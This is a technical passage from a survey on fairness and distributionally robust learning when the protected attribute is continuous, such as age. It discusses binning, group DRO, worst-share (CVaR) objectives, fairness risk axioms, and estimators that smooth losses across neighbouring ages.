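The decision tree that protected only the cut at age 25 had a gap more than twice as large at another age. Raff and colleagues explain that with a single cut, the tree can still discriminate at nearby ages, such as 21 to 24 or 26 to 30. Protecting age as a number did better even at 25. However, all these gaps are small, and the dataset has only 1,000 people.

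The random forests had no measurable discrimination at any threshold, with an accuracy of 70.0%. Since 70% of the applicants in this dataset have good credit, a model that predicts good credit for everyone would be equally accurate. The maximum over thresholds can also miss a disparity confined to a few years in the middle of the range, because each side of a threshold is itself a broad band and such a disparity has little effect on either average.

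Cut points can also be chosen to balance demographic groups within each bin. Asudeh, Asoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Binning for Fairness-aware Attribute Representation*, call a set of bins unbiased when every bin contains each group in the same proportion as the whole dataset. They want to avoid cases such as a disadvantaged group filling most of the lowest income bin, since models trained on the binned data can inherit the imbalance. When they cut age in German Credit into six bins of equal size, their measure of the imbalance between the sexes was 0.25, where 0 is perfect balance. In further tests on that dataset, exactly balanced bins did not exist in about a third of cases, rising to nearly 60% when they asked for more bins. Allowing an imbalance of up to 0.03 always produced a solution in these tests.

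Asudeh and colleagues then roughly halved the imbalance in three binned attributes and retrained a logistic regression to flag high-risk loans. The gap between the shares of men and women it flagged fell from 5.5 percentage points to 0.5. Accuracy rose from 67% to 70%, but the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the flagged class, fell from 0.25 to 0.18. Together, these changes imply that the model correctly identified fewer high-risk loans, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the model flagged fewer people. Asudeh and colleagues stress that balanced bins do not guarantee a fair model.

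Demographic balance does not bring a band's average risk closer to the risk at its worst age, and can move it further away. In their toy example, balancing four bands of four people each produces bands of six, two, four and four. A band that has to widen to reach the right proportions can average over more of the risk curve.

### Comparisons within a band

*Lost in the Bins* (Liu, 2026) notes that a band average correctly describes the people in the band, but shows that the same bands can invalidate a causal comparison. Suppose a drug has no effect on an illness, and the risk of the illness rises by one percentage point per year of age. If the treated people in the band 60 to 69 have an average age of 67 and the untreated people an average age of 63, the drug will appear to raise the risk by four percentage points, even though a comparison of people of exactly the same age would show no effect.

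Liu derives a general formula for the bias. Let μ₀(x) be the expected outcome without treatment for people whose exact attribute value is x, and assume that treated and untreated people with the same x would have the same average outcome without treatment. The estimate based on bands then equals the true average effect on the treated plus a bias. The bias is the average μ₀(x) of the treated people in a band minus that of the untreated people in the same band, averaged over the bands with each band weighted by its number of treated people. It disappears if μ₀ is constant within each band, or if everyone in the same band is equally likely to be treated.

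In Liu's numerical examples with a smooth μ₀, the bias shrank steadily as the number of equal-width bins rose from two to six. The decrease was not steady when μ₀ had a jump halfway along the range, because the jump falls on a bin boundary when the number of bins is even but inside the middle bin when it is odd.

Cutting an attribute into bands can affect a study's practical conclusions. Liu reanalysed data from a 1998 study of voluntary military service that gave applicants' test scores only in groups. The usual estimates suggested that service lowered the 1986 earnings of white applicants and raised the 1986 and 1991 earnings of nonwhite applicants. The direction of these effects was no longer clear when Liu made a weaker assumption, which let the average earnings that could not be observed lie anywhere within the range of the observed averages for the same score group and its neighbours.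 The analysis still found a gain in 1982 earnings, when many veterans were drawing military pay.

Fairness audits that cross age bands with another attribute face the same problem. Suppose the error rates are again 5% below age 80 and 30% above, for both sexes. If 40% of the women in the "60 and over" band are over 80 but only 25% of the men are, the band's error rate is 15% for women and 11.25% for men. The audit would show a difference between the sexes even though women and men of the same age have the same error rate.

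### Training on bands that mix the relevant people

Group DRO gives everyone in a band the same weight, so it cannot favour the worst-off people within it. Suppose again that ages run evenly from 20 to 90, that the outcome is 1 for people over 80 and 0 for everyone else, and that the model must output one number for everybody, with squared error as the loss. ERM outputs 1/7, which gives the over-80s a loss of 0.73. With two groups, "under 60" and "60 and over", group DRO outputs 1/3, which gives the over-80s a loss of 0.44. Even when the adversary puts all its weight on the older band, two-thirds of that weight goes to people under 80. With the cut at 80 instead, group DRO outputs 1/2, and both groups have a loss of 0.25.

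The wrong bands still helped somewhat in that example, but Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) show in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* that badly drawn groups can remove nearly all of the benefit. They compared groups that matched the relevant subpopulations with groups that mixed them, and in both cases measured accuracy on the worst true subpopulation. For the CelebA blond-hair task, they built two mixed groups. The first contained most of the dark-haired men and no blond men, so being male perfectly predicted dark hair in that group. The second contained all 1,387 blond men, an equal number of dark-haired men and 48,749 dark-haired women.

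Blond men are the subpopulation that needs extra weight, but they make up only 2.7% of the second group. Any weight on that group goes mainly to dark-haired women, which teaches the network to associate being female with dark hair. Weight on the first group strengthens the link between being male and dark hair. No mixture of the two groups can raise the share of blond men above 2.7%. Putting about 69% of the weight on the second group would make hair colour independent of gender, but the adversary sets the weights by the groups' average losses, which need not lead to that mixture.

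Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on MultiNLI and on a collection of tweets labelled for toxicity. The table gives accuracy on the worst true subpopulation. Its last column shows their own method, which also gives more weight to individual high-loss examples within each group.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO, matching groups | Group DRO, mixed groups | Their method, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
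| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Toxic tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

The mixed groups for CelebA and MultiNLI were designed to cause conflict, so these two results show what can happen rather than what usually does. The tweet groups were more natural, since they were based only on the writer's predicted dialect, whereas the matching groups combined dialect with the toxicity label. Group DRO did no better when a clustering algorithm formed the groups, scoring 32.8% on the worst subpopulation.

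The alternative method recovered much of the loss, but on CelebA it lowered average accuracy from 95.8% to 89.3%. It still required knowing the true subpopulations, which Zhou and colleagues used on the validation set to choose the best version of each model. Someone who has only age bands and does not know where the risk changes would lack that information.

These experiments used categorical groups, but the mechanism applies to age bands too. It is most harmful when a band combines people who need opposite corrections. If a model overestimates risk at 62 and underestimates it at 85, extra weight on "60 and over" adds pressure to both lower and raise its estimates, and the correction for the younger people can dominate because there are more of them.

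### When the target is continuous as well

The groups in Waterbirds combine an attribute with a label. If the label is a number, such as a temperature, someone has to cut it into bands before such groups exist, even when the attribute is categorical. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this reverse of the age problem. Its datasets include UTKFace, where a network estimates a person's age from a photograph and race is the spurious attribute. In SkyFinder, the label is the temperature in a webcam image and the attribute is which of 47 cameras took it. In PovertyMap, the label is a poverty index for a satellite image and the attribute is one of 20 countries. Each group combines a band of the label with one value of the attribute, such as faces of one race in one age range.

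Many of these combinations have few training examples and some have none. An empty group has no loss to estimate, so group DRO cannot give it any weight, even though the test set may contain its members. ERM's mean absolute error on UTKFace was 4.3 years for groups with more than 100 training images and 9.8 years for groups with none.

Xu and colleagues argue that treating the bands as unrelated groups discards useful information. In one experiment they coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that each colour went mainly with one range of targets. When the task was to classify the digit, the network tended to fail completely on unfamiliar combinations of digit and colour. When the task was to estimate the angle of a rotated digit, the error grew gradually as the angle moved away from those common for that colour. A sparse band next to a full one should therefore have lower error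 than an isolated band with the same number of examples.

Their method builds on label distribution smoothing (LDS), an existing technique that replaces the count in each target band with a weighted average of its own count and those of nearby bands. Suppose the weights are a half for the band itself and a quarter for each neighbour. A band with 4 examples between two bands of 100 then has a smoothed count of 52, while a band with 4 examples and empty neighbours has a smoothed count of 2. If training weights each example by one over the square root of the smoothed count, an example in the isolated band counts about five times as much as one in the other band.

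LDS normally ignores the attribute. Xu and colleagues apply it within each attribute value and then smooth a second time across similar values:

smoothed count for band b and value a = sum over all values a′ of K(a, a′) × count for band b and value a′.

K(a, a′) is larger when a and a′ are more alike. One version of the method, L-MDS, treats two countries as alike if their poverty indices have similar distributions. The other, F-MDS, treats them as alike if the network represents their images in similar ways. Each example's weight is a product of two factors, one from each kind of smoothing, and each factor falls as the corresponding smoothed count rises. The network then minimises a weighted average of its errors, whereas group DRO minimises the maximum group error. A low average does not guarantee a low error for any particular group. Smoothing adds no examples to an empty group, so it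 can help there only by changing what the network learns from neighbouring groups.

The table shows mean absolute errors, averaged over five training runs. "Worst value" means the race, camera or country with the highest error.

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Group DRO | LDS | L-MDS | F-MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace (years) | Overall | 7.39 | 7.43 | 7.23 | 7.30 | 7.22 |
| | Worst value | 9.19 | 9.02 | 8.90 | 8.94 | 8.71 |
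| | Empty groups | 9.83 | 9.90 | 9.46 | 9.79 | 9.54 |
| SkyFinder (°C) | Overall | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.85 | 3.54 | 3.56 |
| | Worst value | 5.95 | 6.00 | 6.44 | 5.81 | 5.81 |
| | Empty groups | 5.22 | 5.04 | 5.26 | 4.78 | 4.74 |
| PovertyMap (index) | Overall | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.501 | 0.486 | 0.488 |
| | Worst value | 0.679 | 0.648 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| | Empty groups | 0.744 | 0.757 | 0.714 | 0.720 | 0.719 |

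The results for SkyFinder are the most convincing. Both versions of the new method reduced the error on empty groups by almost half a degree, with a standard deviation between runs of at most about 0.1. The overall error was also below ERM's at every setting that Xu and colleagues tried. But the error on the worst camera fell by only 0.14 degrees, and the standard deviation there was as high as 0.2. A much simpler method, which weights examples by the inverse square root of the count without smoothing across cameras, did about as well, with errors of 3.53 overall and 4.75 on empty groups.

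On UTKFace, F-MDS and plain LDS differ in overall error by 0.01 years, far below the standard deviation of 0.1. F-MDS's advantage over ERM is larger but depends on the settings. Across the 12 combinations of kernel and weighting rule Xu and colleagues list for F-MDS, the overall error ranges from 7.22 to 7.46, a range that includes ERM's 7.39. The 7.22 comes from a different setting than the one their appendix gives for the image experiments. At the stated setting, the error is 7.32, less than one standard deviation better than ERM.

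The PovertyMap results support few firm conclusions. Their standard deviations are rounded to 0.0, so they could be as large as 0.05, and most of the differences between methods are smaller than that. The test set has only 545 images, or about 27 per country, so it is uncertain which country has the highest error and how large that error is.

The worst group on UTKFace is very small, probably a single test photograph. Its error, the highest among the empty groups, was 73.6 years for ERM and 71.8 for group DRO, with standard deviations of 7.3 and 11.7. For both methods, the arithmetic and geometric means of the errors in that group are identical, which happens only when all the errors are equal.

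Group DRO itself made little difference. Its overall error on UTKFace was within noise of ERM's, and it did not improve the worst camera on SkyFinder. Its best result was for the worst country in PovertyMap, where the noise is hardest to judge. It is hard to draw a lesson about bands from these results because Xu and colleagues give the step size for their group DRO baseline (0.01) but not its groups. The baseline may have used the attribute alone, which would give 5 groups on UTKFace and mix the relevant subpopulations, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Or it may have used every nonempty combination of attribute and target band, which would give many more groups, many of them with too few examples to estimate their loss reliably.

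## Can the maximum be replaced by an average over the worst-off share?

An alternative to fixing age bands in advance is to set only how large a group must be and use the risk curve to determine who is in it. A model is then judged by its average loss over, say, the worst-off tenth of the population, instead of by the highest point of its risk curve.

### An average over subpopulations

Pick a person at random and look up the conditional risk at that person's age. The result, r(A), is a random variable. Now choose a share floor α, the smallest share of the population that the guarantee has to cover. The worst-share average, which Duchi and colleagues call the worst-case subpopulation risk, is

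W(α) = the supremum of the average of r(A) over all subpopulations that hold at least a share α of the people.

A subpopulation may include some ages and leave out others, or include half the people of a given age, but people of the same age must be chosen without regard to their losses. Without this restriction, the result is the tail average of individual losses, a different and usually larger quantity. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) also distinguishes this quantity from tail averages of expected risk.

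The formula comes from finance, where its names include conditional value at risk (CVaR) and expected shortfall. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, traces such measures to the problem of how much money a bank should hold against future losses.

A supremum over infinitely many subpopulations looks hard to compute, but an equivalent form, known as the dual, replaces it with a search for a single number, the threshold η:

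W(α) = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[max(r(A) − η, 0)] }.

For any threshold η, the average risk in a permitted subpopulation is η plus the subpopulation's average of r(A) − η. Replacing negative differences with zero cannot lower this average. Nobody's weight in the subpopulation exceeds 1/α times their weight in the whole population, so the subpopulation's average of the resulting differences is at most 1/α times their average over the whole population. Adding η to this last quantity therefore gives an upper bound on W(α). If a share α of people have risks above η, the subpopulation consisting of those people attains the bound.

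Suppose that a is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that r(a) = a². The worst-off share α has values of a from 1 − α to 1, so

W(α) = (1/α) × ∫ a² da from 1 − α to 1 = 1 − α + α²/3.

| Share floor α | Worst-off values of a | Threshold η | Worst-share average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.583 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.903 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 to 1 | 0.980 | 0.990 |

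At α = 0.5, the dual formula gives 0.667 for a threshold of η = 0 and 0.638 for η = 0.5. Its minimum is 0.583, at η = 0.25.

To train a model on this objective, one minimises over θ and η together, and the problem stays convex if the losses are convex. The single threshold η replaces the per-group weights of group DRO, however many ages there are. The formula assumes that r(a) is known, and learning it when each age occurs only once is a separate problem.

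### Why a single age no longer matters

Both forms of W(α) contain only averages, so any two versions of r give the same value. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that the tail average depends only on the distribution of the random variable and changes continuously with α. In the earlier example of a risk curve changed only at age 47.3, W(α) is 0.1 for both versions and every α.

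Changing the risk on a range of ages that holds a small but positive share of the population also has a small effect on W(α). If the range holds a share s of the population, it can make up at most a share s/α of any permitted subpopulation. For losses between 0 and 1, changing the risk there therefore moves W(α) by at most s/α. In the earlier example, 0.01% of people had a loss of 1 and everyone else had a risk of 0.1, which raised the essential supremum from 0.1 to 1. The worst-share average at α = 5% rises only to 0.1018.

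W(α) ranges from the average loss to the worst-case loss. At α = 1, the only permitted subpopulation is the whole population, so W(1) is the average loss and training is ordinary ERM. As α falls towards 0, smaller subpopulations are permitted, so W(α) rises to the essential supremum of the loss, which equals the supremum of the average losses over all groups with positive probability.

With a known Lipschitz constant L, the worst-share average also limits the risk at every single age. If ages are spread evenly over D years, the share α closest to the peak of the curve lies on average no more than αD/2 years from it, so

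sup r ≤ W(α) + LαD/2.

For a 70-year age range, L = 0.01 per year and α = 10%, the last term is 0.035. Seven-year bands have the same maximum shortfall when ages are evenly spread, but a boundary between bands can split a range of ages with a high error rate, so that each part is averaged with ages that have lower error. The worst-share average avoids this because it has no fixed boundaries. For example, if the error rate is 30% between ages 50 and 60 and 5% elsewhere from 20 to 90, W(10%) is 30%, while the highest average among the seven-year bands in the earlier example is 22.9%.

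When an attribute has a list of separate values, the worst-share average can exceed the average risk of any combination of whole groups that makes up at least that share. Suppose the worst group holds 6% of the population and has a risk of 0.5, the next holds 20% and has a risk of 0.2, and everyone else has a risk of 0.1. At α = 10%, the worst-share average takes all of the first group and a fifth of the second, which gives 0.38. No combination of whole groups with at least 10% of the population averages more than 0.27. Acerbi and Tasche give a similar example and prove that the discrepancy disappears when the risk is a function of a continuous variable. If that variable is exact age, for example, some set of ages always makes up exactly the required share.

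W(α) can support a claim about fairness or one about robustness. Royset imagines two decision makers who always agree. One trusts the assumed probabilities and cares about the worst outcomes, while the other cares only about the average but suspects that the true probabilities may be up to 1/α times the assumed ones. If a model has W(10%) = 0.2, the fairness claim is that the worst-off tenth of today's population has an average loss of 0.2. The robustness claim is that the average loss stays at or below 0.2 in any future population where no age is more than ten times as common as it is now.

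The robustness claim assumes that losses at each age keep the same distribution. Duchi and colleagues warn that this assumption can be too optimistic when unmeasured variables, such as income or location, affect the outcome and differ between subpopulations.

### What a fairness measure should satisfy

There are many other ways to summarise a risk curve in one number. Williamson and Menon (2019), in *Fairness risk measures*, ask which of them make sense as training objectives. They call a model perfectly fair if every group has the same average loss, so that r(A) is constant. A fairness risk measure turns the distribution of r(A) into a number to minimise, and must satisfy seven axioms.

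| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | A blend of two risk curves scores no higher than the same blend of their scores | Splitting people into finer groups cannot lower the score |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every loss doubles the score | The best model does not depend on the units |
| Monotonicity | Lowering risks never raises the score | Improvements do not count against a model |
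| Lower semicontinuity | The curves scoring at most a given number form a closed set | Limits behave properly |
| Translation invariance | Adding a constant to every loss adds it to the score | The inequality between groups has not changed |
| Aversity | The score exceeds the average risk unless all risks are equal | Departures from perfect fairness carry a penalty |
| Law invariance | Only the distribution of risks matters | It makes no difference which group has which risk |

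Williamson and Menon regard positive homogeneity as desirable but not essential, and argue that relaxing any of the other properties causes problems. Convexity and monotonicity together also keep the training problem convex when the losses are convex.

The worst-share average satisfies all seven axioms for any α below 1. ERM fails aversity because its score is the average risk. For a finite list of groups, the worst-share average approaches the maximum as α falls to 0. Williamson and Menon link the maximum to John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members. For a continuous attribute, the limit is the essential supremum, which also satisfies the axioms. The literal supremum over ages breaks law invariance, because two versions of r that differ at one age have the same distribution but can have different suprema.

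Williamson and Menon also consider the average risk plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and reject it on the mistaken ground that it is not convex. The axiom it breaks is monotonicity, because it can rise when risks fall, whereas the worst-share average never does. If everyone has a risk of 0.5, the average plus one standard deviation is 0.5. If a tenth of the people alone then improve to a risk of 0, the average falls to 0.45 but the standard deviation rises to 0.15, for a total of 0.6. Training on this score could therefore make a model worse for some people merely to bring the groups closer together.

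The axioms allow real-valued attributes because they concern the distribution of r(A), which exists whether the groups are discrete or continuous. When a measure compares every pair of groups, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of groups, and Williamson and Menon call such measures infeasible for real-valued attributes. In their own objective, the sum over groups becomes an integral when the attribute is real-valued, as with income.

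The experiments test this extension only weakly. With gender as the attribute in the Adult census data, concentrating on a smaller worst-off share generally lowered accuracy and narrowed the gap between men's and women's true positive rates. The real-valued attribute was a survey weight that differed for nearly everyone, so almost every group had one member and the objective became an average over the individuals with the highest losses.

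Many measures besides CVaR satisfy the seven axioms. Royset reports a theorem that singles out CVaR using different axioms: monotonicity, law invariance, a continuity condition, and a rule that combining risks that peak together does not reduce the total measured risk.

### Constrained f-entropic risk measures

Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, generalise CVaR by limiting the adversary in two ways. They presented the work at AISTATS 2026, a machine-learning conference. Let π be a reference distribution over the groups, such as their population shares. The adversary chooses another distribution ρ to make the average risk as high as possible, subject to

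ρ(g)/π(g) ≤ 1/α for every group g, and D(ρ, π) ≤ β.

The first condition alone gives CVaR. In the second condition, D is an f-divergence, which measures the overall distance between two distributions using a chosen convex function f. Relative entropy is one example.

The extra condition makes the adversary spread its weight more widely, which can weaken the guarantee for small groups. Putting all the weight on a group with share w gives a relative entropy of log(1/w), so the adversary can do this only if w is at least e^(−β). With β = 1, the group must make up at least about 37% of the population, even if α is 5%.

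The definition would make sense for a continuum of groups, but the guarantee for group risks covers only a finite list. Atbir and colleagues prove PAC-Bayesian bounds, which limit how far a trained model's true risk can exceed its measured risk. The limit depends on how far training has moved the model from a starting distribution fixed beforehand. For m groups of sizes nᵢ, the true value of the measure exceeds the measured value by at most

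√( average over π of [ K + log(2m√nᵢ / δ) ] / (2αnᵢ) ),

where K is the term for how far the model has moved and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With 10,000 people, α = 10%, δ = 5% and K = 0 (the most favourable case), the bound is 0.22 for ten groups of 1,000 and 0.73 for a hundred groups of 100. For 10,000 groups of one it is about 8, which is useless for losses between 0 and 1.

Atbir and colleagues give a second bound for groups of one, which depends on the total number of examples. It compares the tail of the measured individual losses with the value expected from another sample of the same size. Neither quantity involves the conditional risk at a given age, so the bound does not extend the guarantee to a risk curve.

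### What the share floor gives up

Replacing the maximum with a tail average can greatly reduce the amount of data an audit needs, even when the list of groups is finite. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studies how many examples it takes to detect that some groups fare differently from the average. Testing the largest gap requires a number of examples proportional to the number of groups. Testing the tail average of the gaps (their CVaR) requires a number proportional to at most the square root of the number of groups. For 10,000 groups, ignoring constants, the requirement falls from 10,000 examples to 100.

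The drawback of replacing the maximum with W(α), the average over the worst-off share α, is that groups smaller than α lose their protection. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that a bound on CVaR covers every subgroup with a share of at least α, while a bound δ on the overall average only limits the average in a subgroup of share w to δ/w. By similar arithmetic, if losses cannot be negative, a group with a share w below α has an average loss of at most αW(α)/w. With W(10%) = 0.2, the limit is 0.4 for a group with 5% of the population. For a group with 2%, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out if losses lie between 0 and 1. A model with a risk of 1 for 1% of people and 0.05 for everyone else has a W(10%) of only 0.145.

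A smaller α protects smaller groups but needs more data. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* shows that, in the worst case, estimating a tail average takes about 1/α times as many examples as estimating an ordinary average to the same accuracy. The 1/α factor applies when each example directly shows the quantity being averaged, but an individual loss does not directly show r(A).

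Which of two models is better can also depend on α. Suppose one model has the risk curve a² from the earlier example and another has a constant risk of 0.6. At α = 50%, the first model is better, with an average risk of 0.583 over the worst-off share. At α = 10%, its average rises to 0.903, which makes it much worse than the second. The preference switches at about α = 47.5%. More data could make the estimates of both curves more precise, but would not settle how large a group has to be before its losses should count on their own.

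Technical criteria do not determine the choice of α either. Atbir and colleagues could not use their bounds to select α, because the bounds were tightest for large α, which did not give the best F-scores. Duchi and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the exact size of the minority to protect. When they trained for the worst-off 15% and tested on the worst-off 5% in a simulation, only one of their three ways of approximating the objective still gave reasonable results.

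### Counting people or counting ages

Group DRO can give a group full weight whatever its size, while the worst-share average W(α) limits a group's weight according to its share of the population. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%. Group DRO can put all its weight on those images, but W(α) at α = 10% can put at most 11.7% there. For W(α) to protect every group as strongly as group DRO does, α must be no larger than the smallest group's share, which is zero when groups are defined by exact age.

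Rare ages can therefore contribute almost nothing to the objective. In the earlier example of a population aged 20 to 90, 2% are over 80, and the error rate is 30% for them and 5% for everyone else. The over-80s make up a fifth of the worst-off tenth, as they did of the top age band, so W(10%) is also 10%.

A reference distribution ν, which measures shares by something other than head count, can restore them:

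W(α; ν) = min over η of { η + (1/α) × ∫ max(r(a) − η, 0) dν(a) }.

If ν is uniform over the ages from 20 to 90, the over-80s have a seventh of the weight, and the worst-share average at α = 10% rises to 30%. Williamson and Menon allow such a weighting, either to treat groups equally or to favour some of them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues let the auditor choose the weights and note that uniform weights give every group an equal guarantee.

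*Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) also uses a chosen distribution over demographic values. For each person, the method generates versions of the input with different demographic values, averages the loss over the worst share α of these versions, and then averages over people. The result measures how sensitive predictions are to demographic values, but does not identify a badly served group.

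A uniform reference distribution is also arbitrary, because it depends on the scale. For incomes from 10,000 to 1,000,000, a distribution uniform in income gives 9% of the weight to people below 100,000, while one uniform in log income gives them 50%. Population shares are the same on either scale.

The reference must also give no weight to any set of ages that has probability zero in the population. The conditional risk r is arbitrary on such a set, so a reference that puts weight on an empty range of ages, or a point mass on an exact age, makes the worst-share average depend on the version of r again.

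The uniform reference makes the average loss of the worst-off share harder to estimate when that share contains few people. In a sample of 1,000 from the population above, the worst-off tenth by head count contains 100 people. Under the uniform reference, it covers seven years of age among the over-80s and contains about 14 people. For a set of ages fixed in advance, the standard 95% interval for the average loss widens from ±0.14 to ±0.36. Each of the 14 people has about 71 times the weight they would have in ERM, and a flexible network could memorise them.

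The bound for finite groups shows the same effect. With one group of 9,900 people and another of 100, changing π from population shares to equal weights makes the excess about five times as large, ignoring slowly varying logarithms. Collecting more data from the smaller group would reduce the excess. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an auditor who can request examples by group can test the CVaR of the gaps with a number of examples that does not grow with the number of groups. Their method needs access to two examples from any group, so if each exact age were a group, it would need two people of exactly the same age.

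## How can that average be learned when each attribute value is seen only once?

The formula for the worst-share average W(α) uses each person's conditional risk r(A), but a dataset holds only one loss per person. ERM avoids this problem because single losses and conditional risks have the same average. The dual formula, however, uses max(r(A) − η, 0), and taking the maximum before the noise has averaged out gives a different answer. Suppose that at every age a person has a 10% chance of a loss of 1 and otherwise a loss of 0. The conditional risk is 0.1 everywhere, so W(10%) is 0.1. If single losses replace r(A), the worst-off tenth of the sample is the tenth with a loss of 1, and the estimate is about 1. A larger sample does not help, because each new person also has a new age.

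### Several outcomes for the same value

The problem shrinks when each attribute value comes with several outcomes. Duchi and colleagues analyse a sample of n values with m outcomes for each. They average the m losses at each value and use these averages in place of r(A) in the formula. In the example above, with many values in the sample, the estimate of W(10%) falls from 1 with one outcome per value to 0.28 with ten and about 0.16 with a hundred.

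For a fixed model with losses between 0 and M, the error is at most

C × (M/α) × √( (1 + log(1/δ)) / min{m, n} )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a universal constant. The smaller of m and n sets the bound, so 10,000 values with ten outcomes each get no better a guarantee than ten values with ten outcomes each.

This is not possible for exact ages, because they do not repeat. For a model that is already trained, *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) derives an estimate of W(α) that corrects for the error in an estimated risk curve. Training is harder, because the risk curve changes whenever the model does.

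### The tail of individual losses

One way round the problem is to accept the single losses and minimise their tail. Write ℓ for the loss of one example. The individual-loss tail, which Duchi and colleagues call joint DRO, is

T(α) = min over η of { η + (1/α) × E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] },

the average loss over the share α of examples with the highest losses. It is never below W(α). To see why, fix a threshold η and an age a. The function max(x − η, 0) is convex in x, so by Jensen's inequality its value at the average loss is at most the average of its values:

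max(r(a) − η, 0) ≤ E[max(ℓ − η, 0) given A = a].

Averaging over ages and adding η gives the same inequality between the two dual formulas at every η, and therefore between their minima. So a model with a low individual-loss tail also has a low worst-share average for any attribute, including unrecorded ones. Training on the tail also takes little computation. For convex losses, *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) gives algorithms whose number of gradient evaluations does not depend on the sample size or the dimension.

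The bound can be very loose, and minimising it can then lead to the wrong model. Duchi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression on one variable, x. In a minority of 15%, x is uniform between −1 and 0 and the outcome is exactly |x|. In the majority, x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the outcome is x plus standard normal noise. The model predicts θx and the loss is the absolute error, so the best slope θ is 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority.

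At θ = 1, the conditional risk is 0.80 throughout the majority, all of it due to noise. In the minority it is 2|x|, which averages 1. The worst-share average at α = 15% takes 60% of its weight from the minority. The individual-loss tail takes 75% of its weight from people in the majority whose noise happened to be large. The tail's value is 1.89, and the worst-share average is 1.16.

Working out the best slope under each objective for the whole population gives:

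| Objective | Slope θ | Minority's average loss | Majority's average loss | W(15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 |
| Individual-loss tail | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.06 |
| Worst-share average | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

Training on the individual-loss tail leaves the minority slightly worse off than ERM does. Duchi and colleagues give more approximate slopes. Their slope for ERM is 1, which leaves out the minority's effect on the average, and their slope for the model with the most uniform performance is near 0. The second slope is close to 0.10, which minimises the highest risk at any single x.

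### Smooth weights

Their own estimator starts by rewriting the awkward term so that r(A) no longer appears:

E[max(r(A) − η, 0)] = sup over h of E[h(A) × (ℓ − η)],

where h gives each age a weight between 0 and 1. The best h is 1 at ages whose risk exceeds η and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side is an ordinary average over examples for any given h, so a sample can estimate it. But when every age in the sample is different, an unrestricted h can single out exactly the people with losses above η, which brings back the individual-loss tail. The weights therefore need a constraint that makes people of similar ages count about equally:

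|h(a) − h(a′)| ≤ (L × |a − a′|)^(p−1), with 1 < p ≤ 2.

Functions of this kind are called Hölder continuous, and for p = 2 the condition is the Lipschitz condition from earlier sections.

The constraint causes a difficulty of its own. The best h jumps from 0 to 1, which a smooth function cannot do, so the restricted supremum underestimates W(α). It remains a valid bound only for subpopulations whose make-up changes gradually with age. Duchi and colleagues get back to an upper bound by replacing the average excess risk with a larger quantity, its L^p norm:

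E[max(r(A) − η, 0)] ≤ ( E[max(r(A) − η, 0)^p] )^(1/p).

For the norm, the best weight at age a is proportional to max(r(a) − η, 0)^(p−1). This weight rises gradually from zero as the risk passes the threshold η. So if the risk curve is smooth, the best weights are smooth too, and the smoothness constraint no longer excludes them.

The resulting objective, W_p(α), is more cautious than W(α). Under the norm, the adversary can use any weighting w whose own norm (E[w^q])^(1/q) is at most 1/α, where q = p/(p − 1). Putting all the weight evenly on a share s of the population satisfies this whenever s is at least α^p. With p = 2 and α = 10%, the objective therefore covers groups as small as 1% of the population. For the risk curve a² used earlier, W₂(10%) is 0.991, compared with 0.903 for W(10%) and 0.990 for W(1%).

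### Moving losses between neighbours

With p = 2, the estimator uses the nonnegative weights w₁, …, wₙ that maximise the sample average of wᵢ(ℓᵢ − η). The average of wᵢ² must be at most 1, and the weights of any two people i and j may differ by at most (L/ε) × |Aᵢ − Aⱼ|. The small number ε sets a lower limit on the estimated norm, and in practice L/ε is tuned as a single setting.

The dual of this problem is easier to interpret. It minimises, over nonnegative numbers Bᵢⱼ,

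√( (1/n) Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − tᵢ − η, 0)² ) + (L/(εn²)) Σᵢⱼ |Aᵢ − Aⱼ| × Bᵢⱼ,

where tᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (Bᵢⱼ − Bⱼᵢ). Each Bᵢⱼ is an amount of loss moved from person i to person j at a price proportional to the difference in their ages, and tᵢ is the net amount moved away from person i. Training multiplies the whole expression by 1/α, adds η, and minimises over θ, η and B together. This is a convex problem if the losses are convex.

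If one of ten people aged about 40 has a loss of 1 and the other nine have a loss of 0, spreading the high loss over its neighbours incurs only a small penalty and leaves everyone with 0.1. If ten people aged about 80 each have a loss of 0.5 and everyone with a low loss is decades younger, moving the losses away incurs a large penalty, so most of them stay where they are. In *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, an earlier version of the paper, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong describe the procedure as smoothing losses over nearby observations and giving more weight to those with high smoothed risk.

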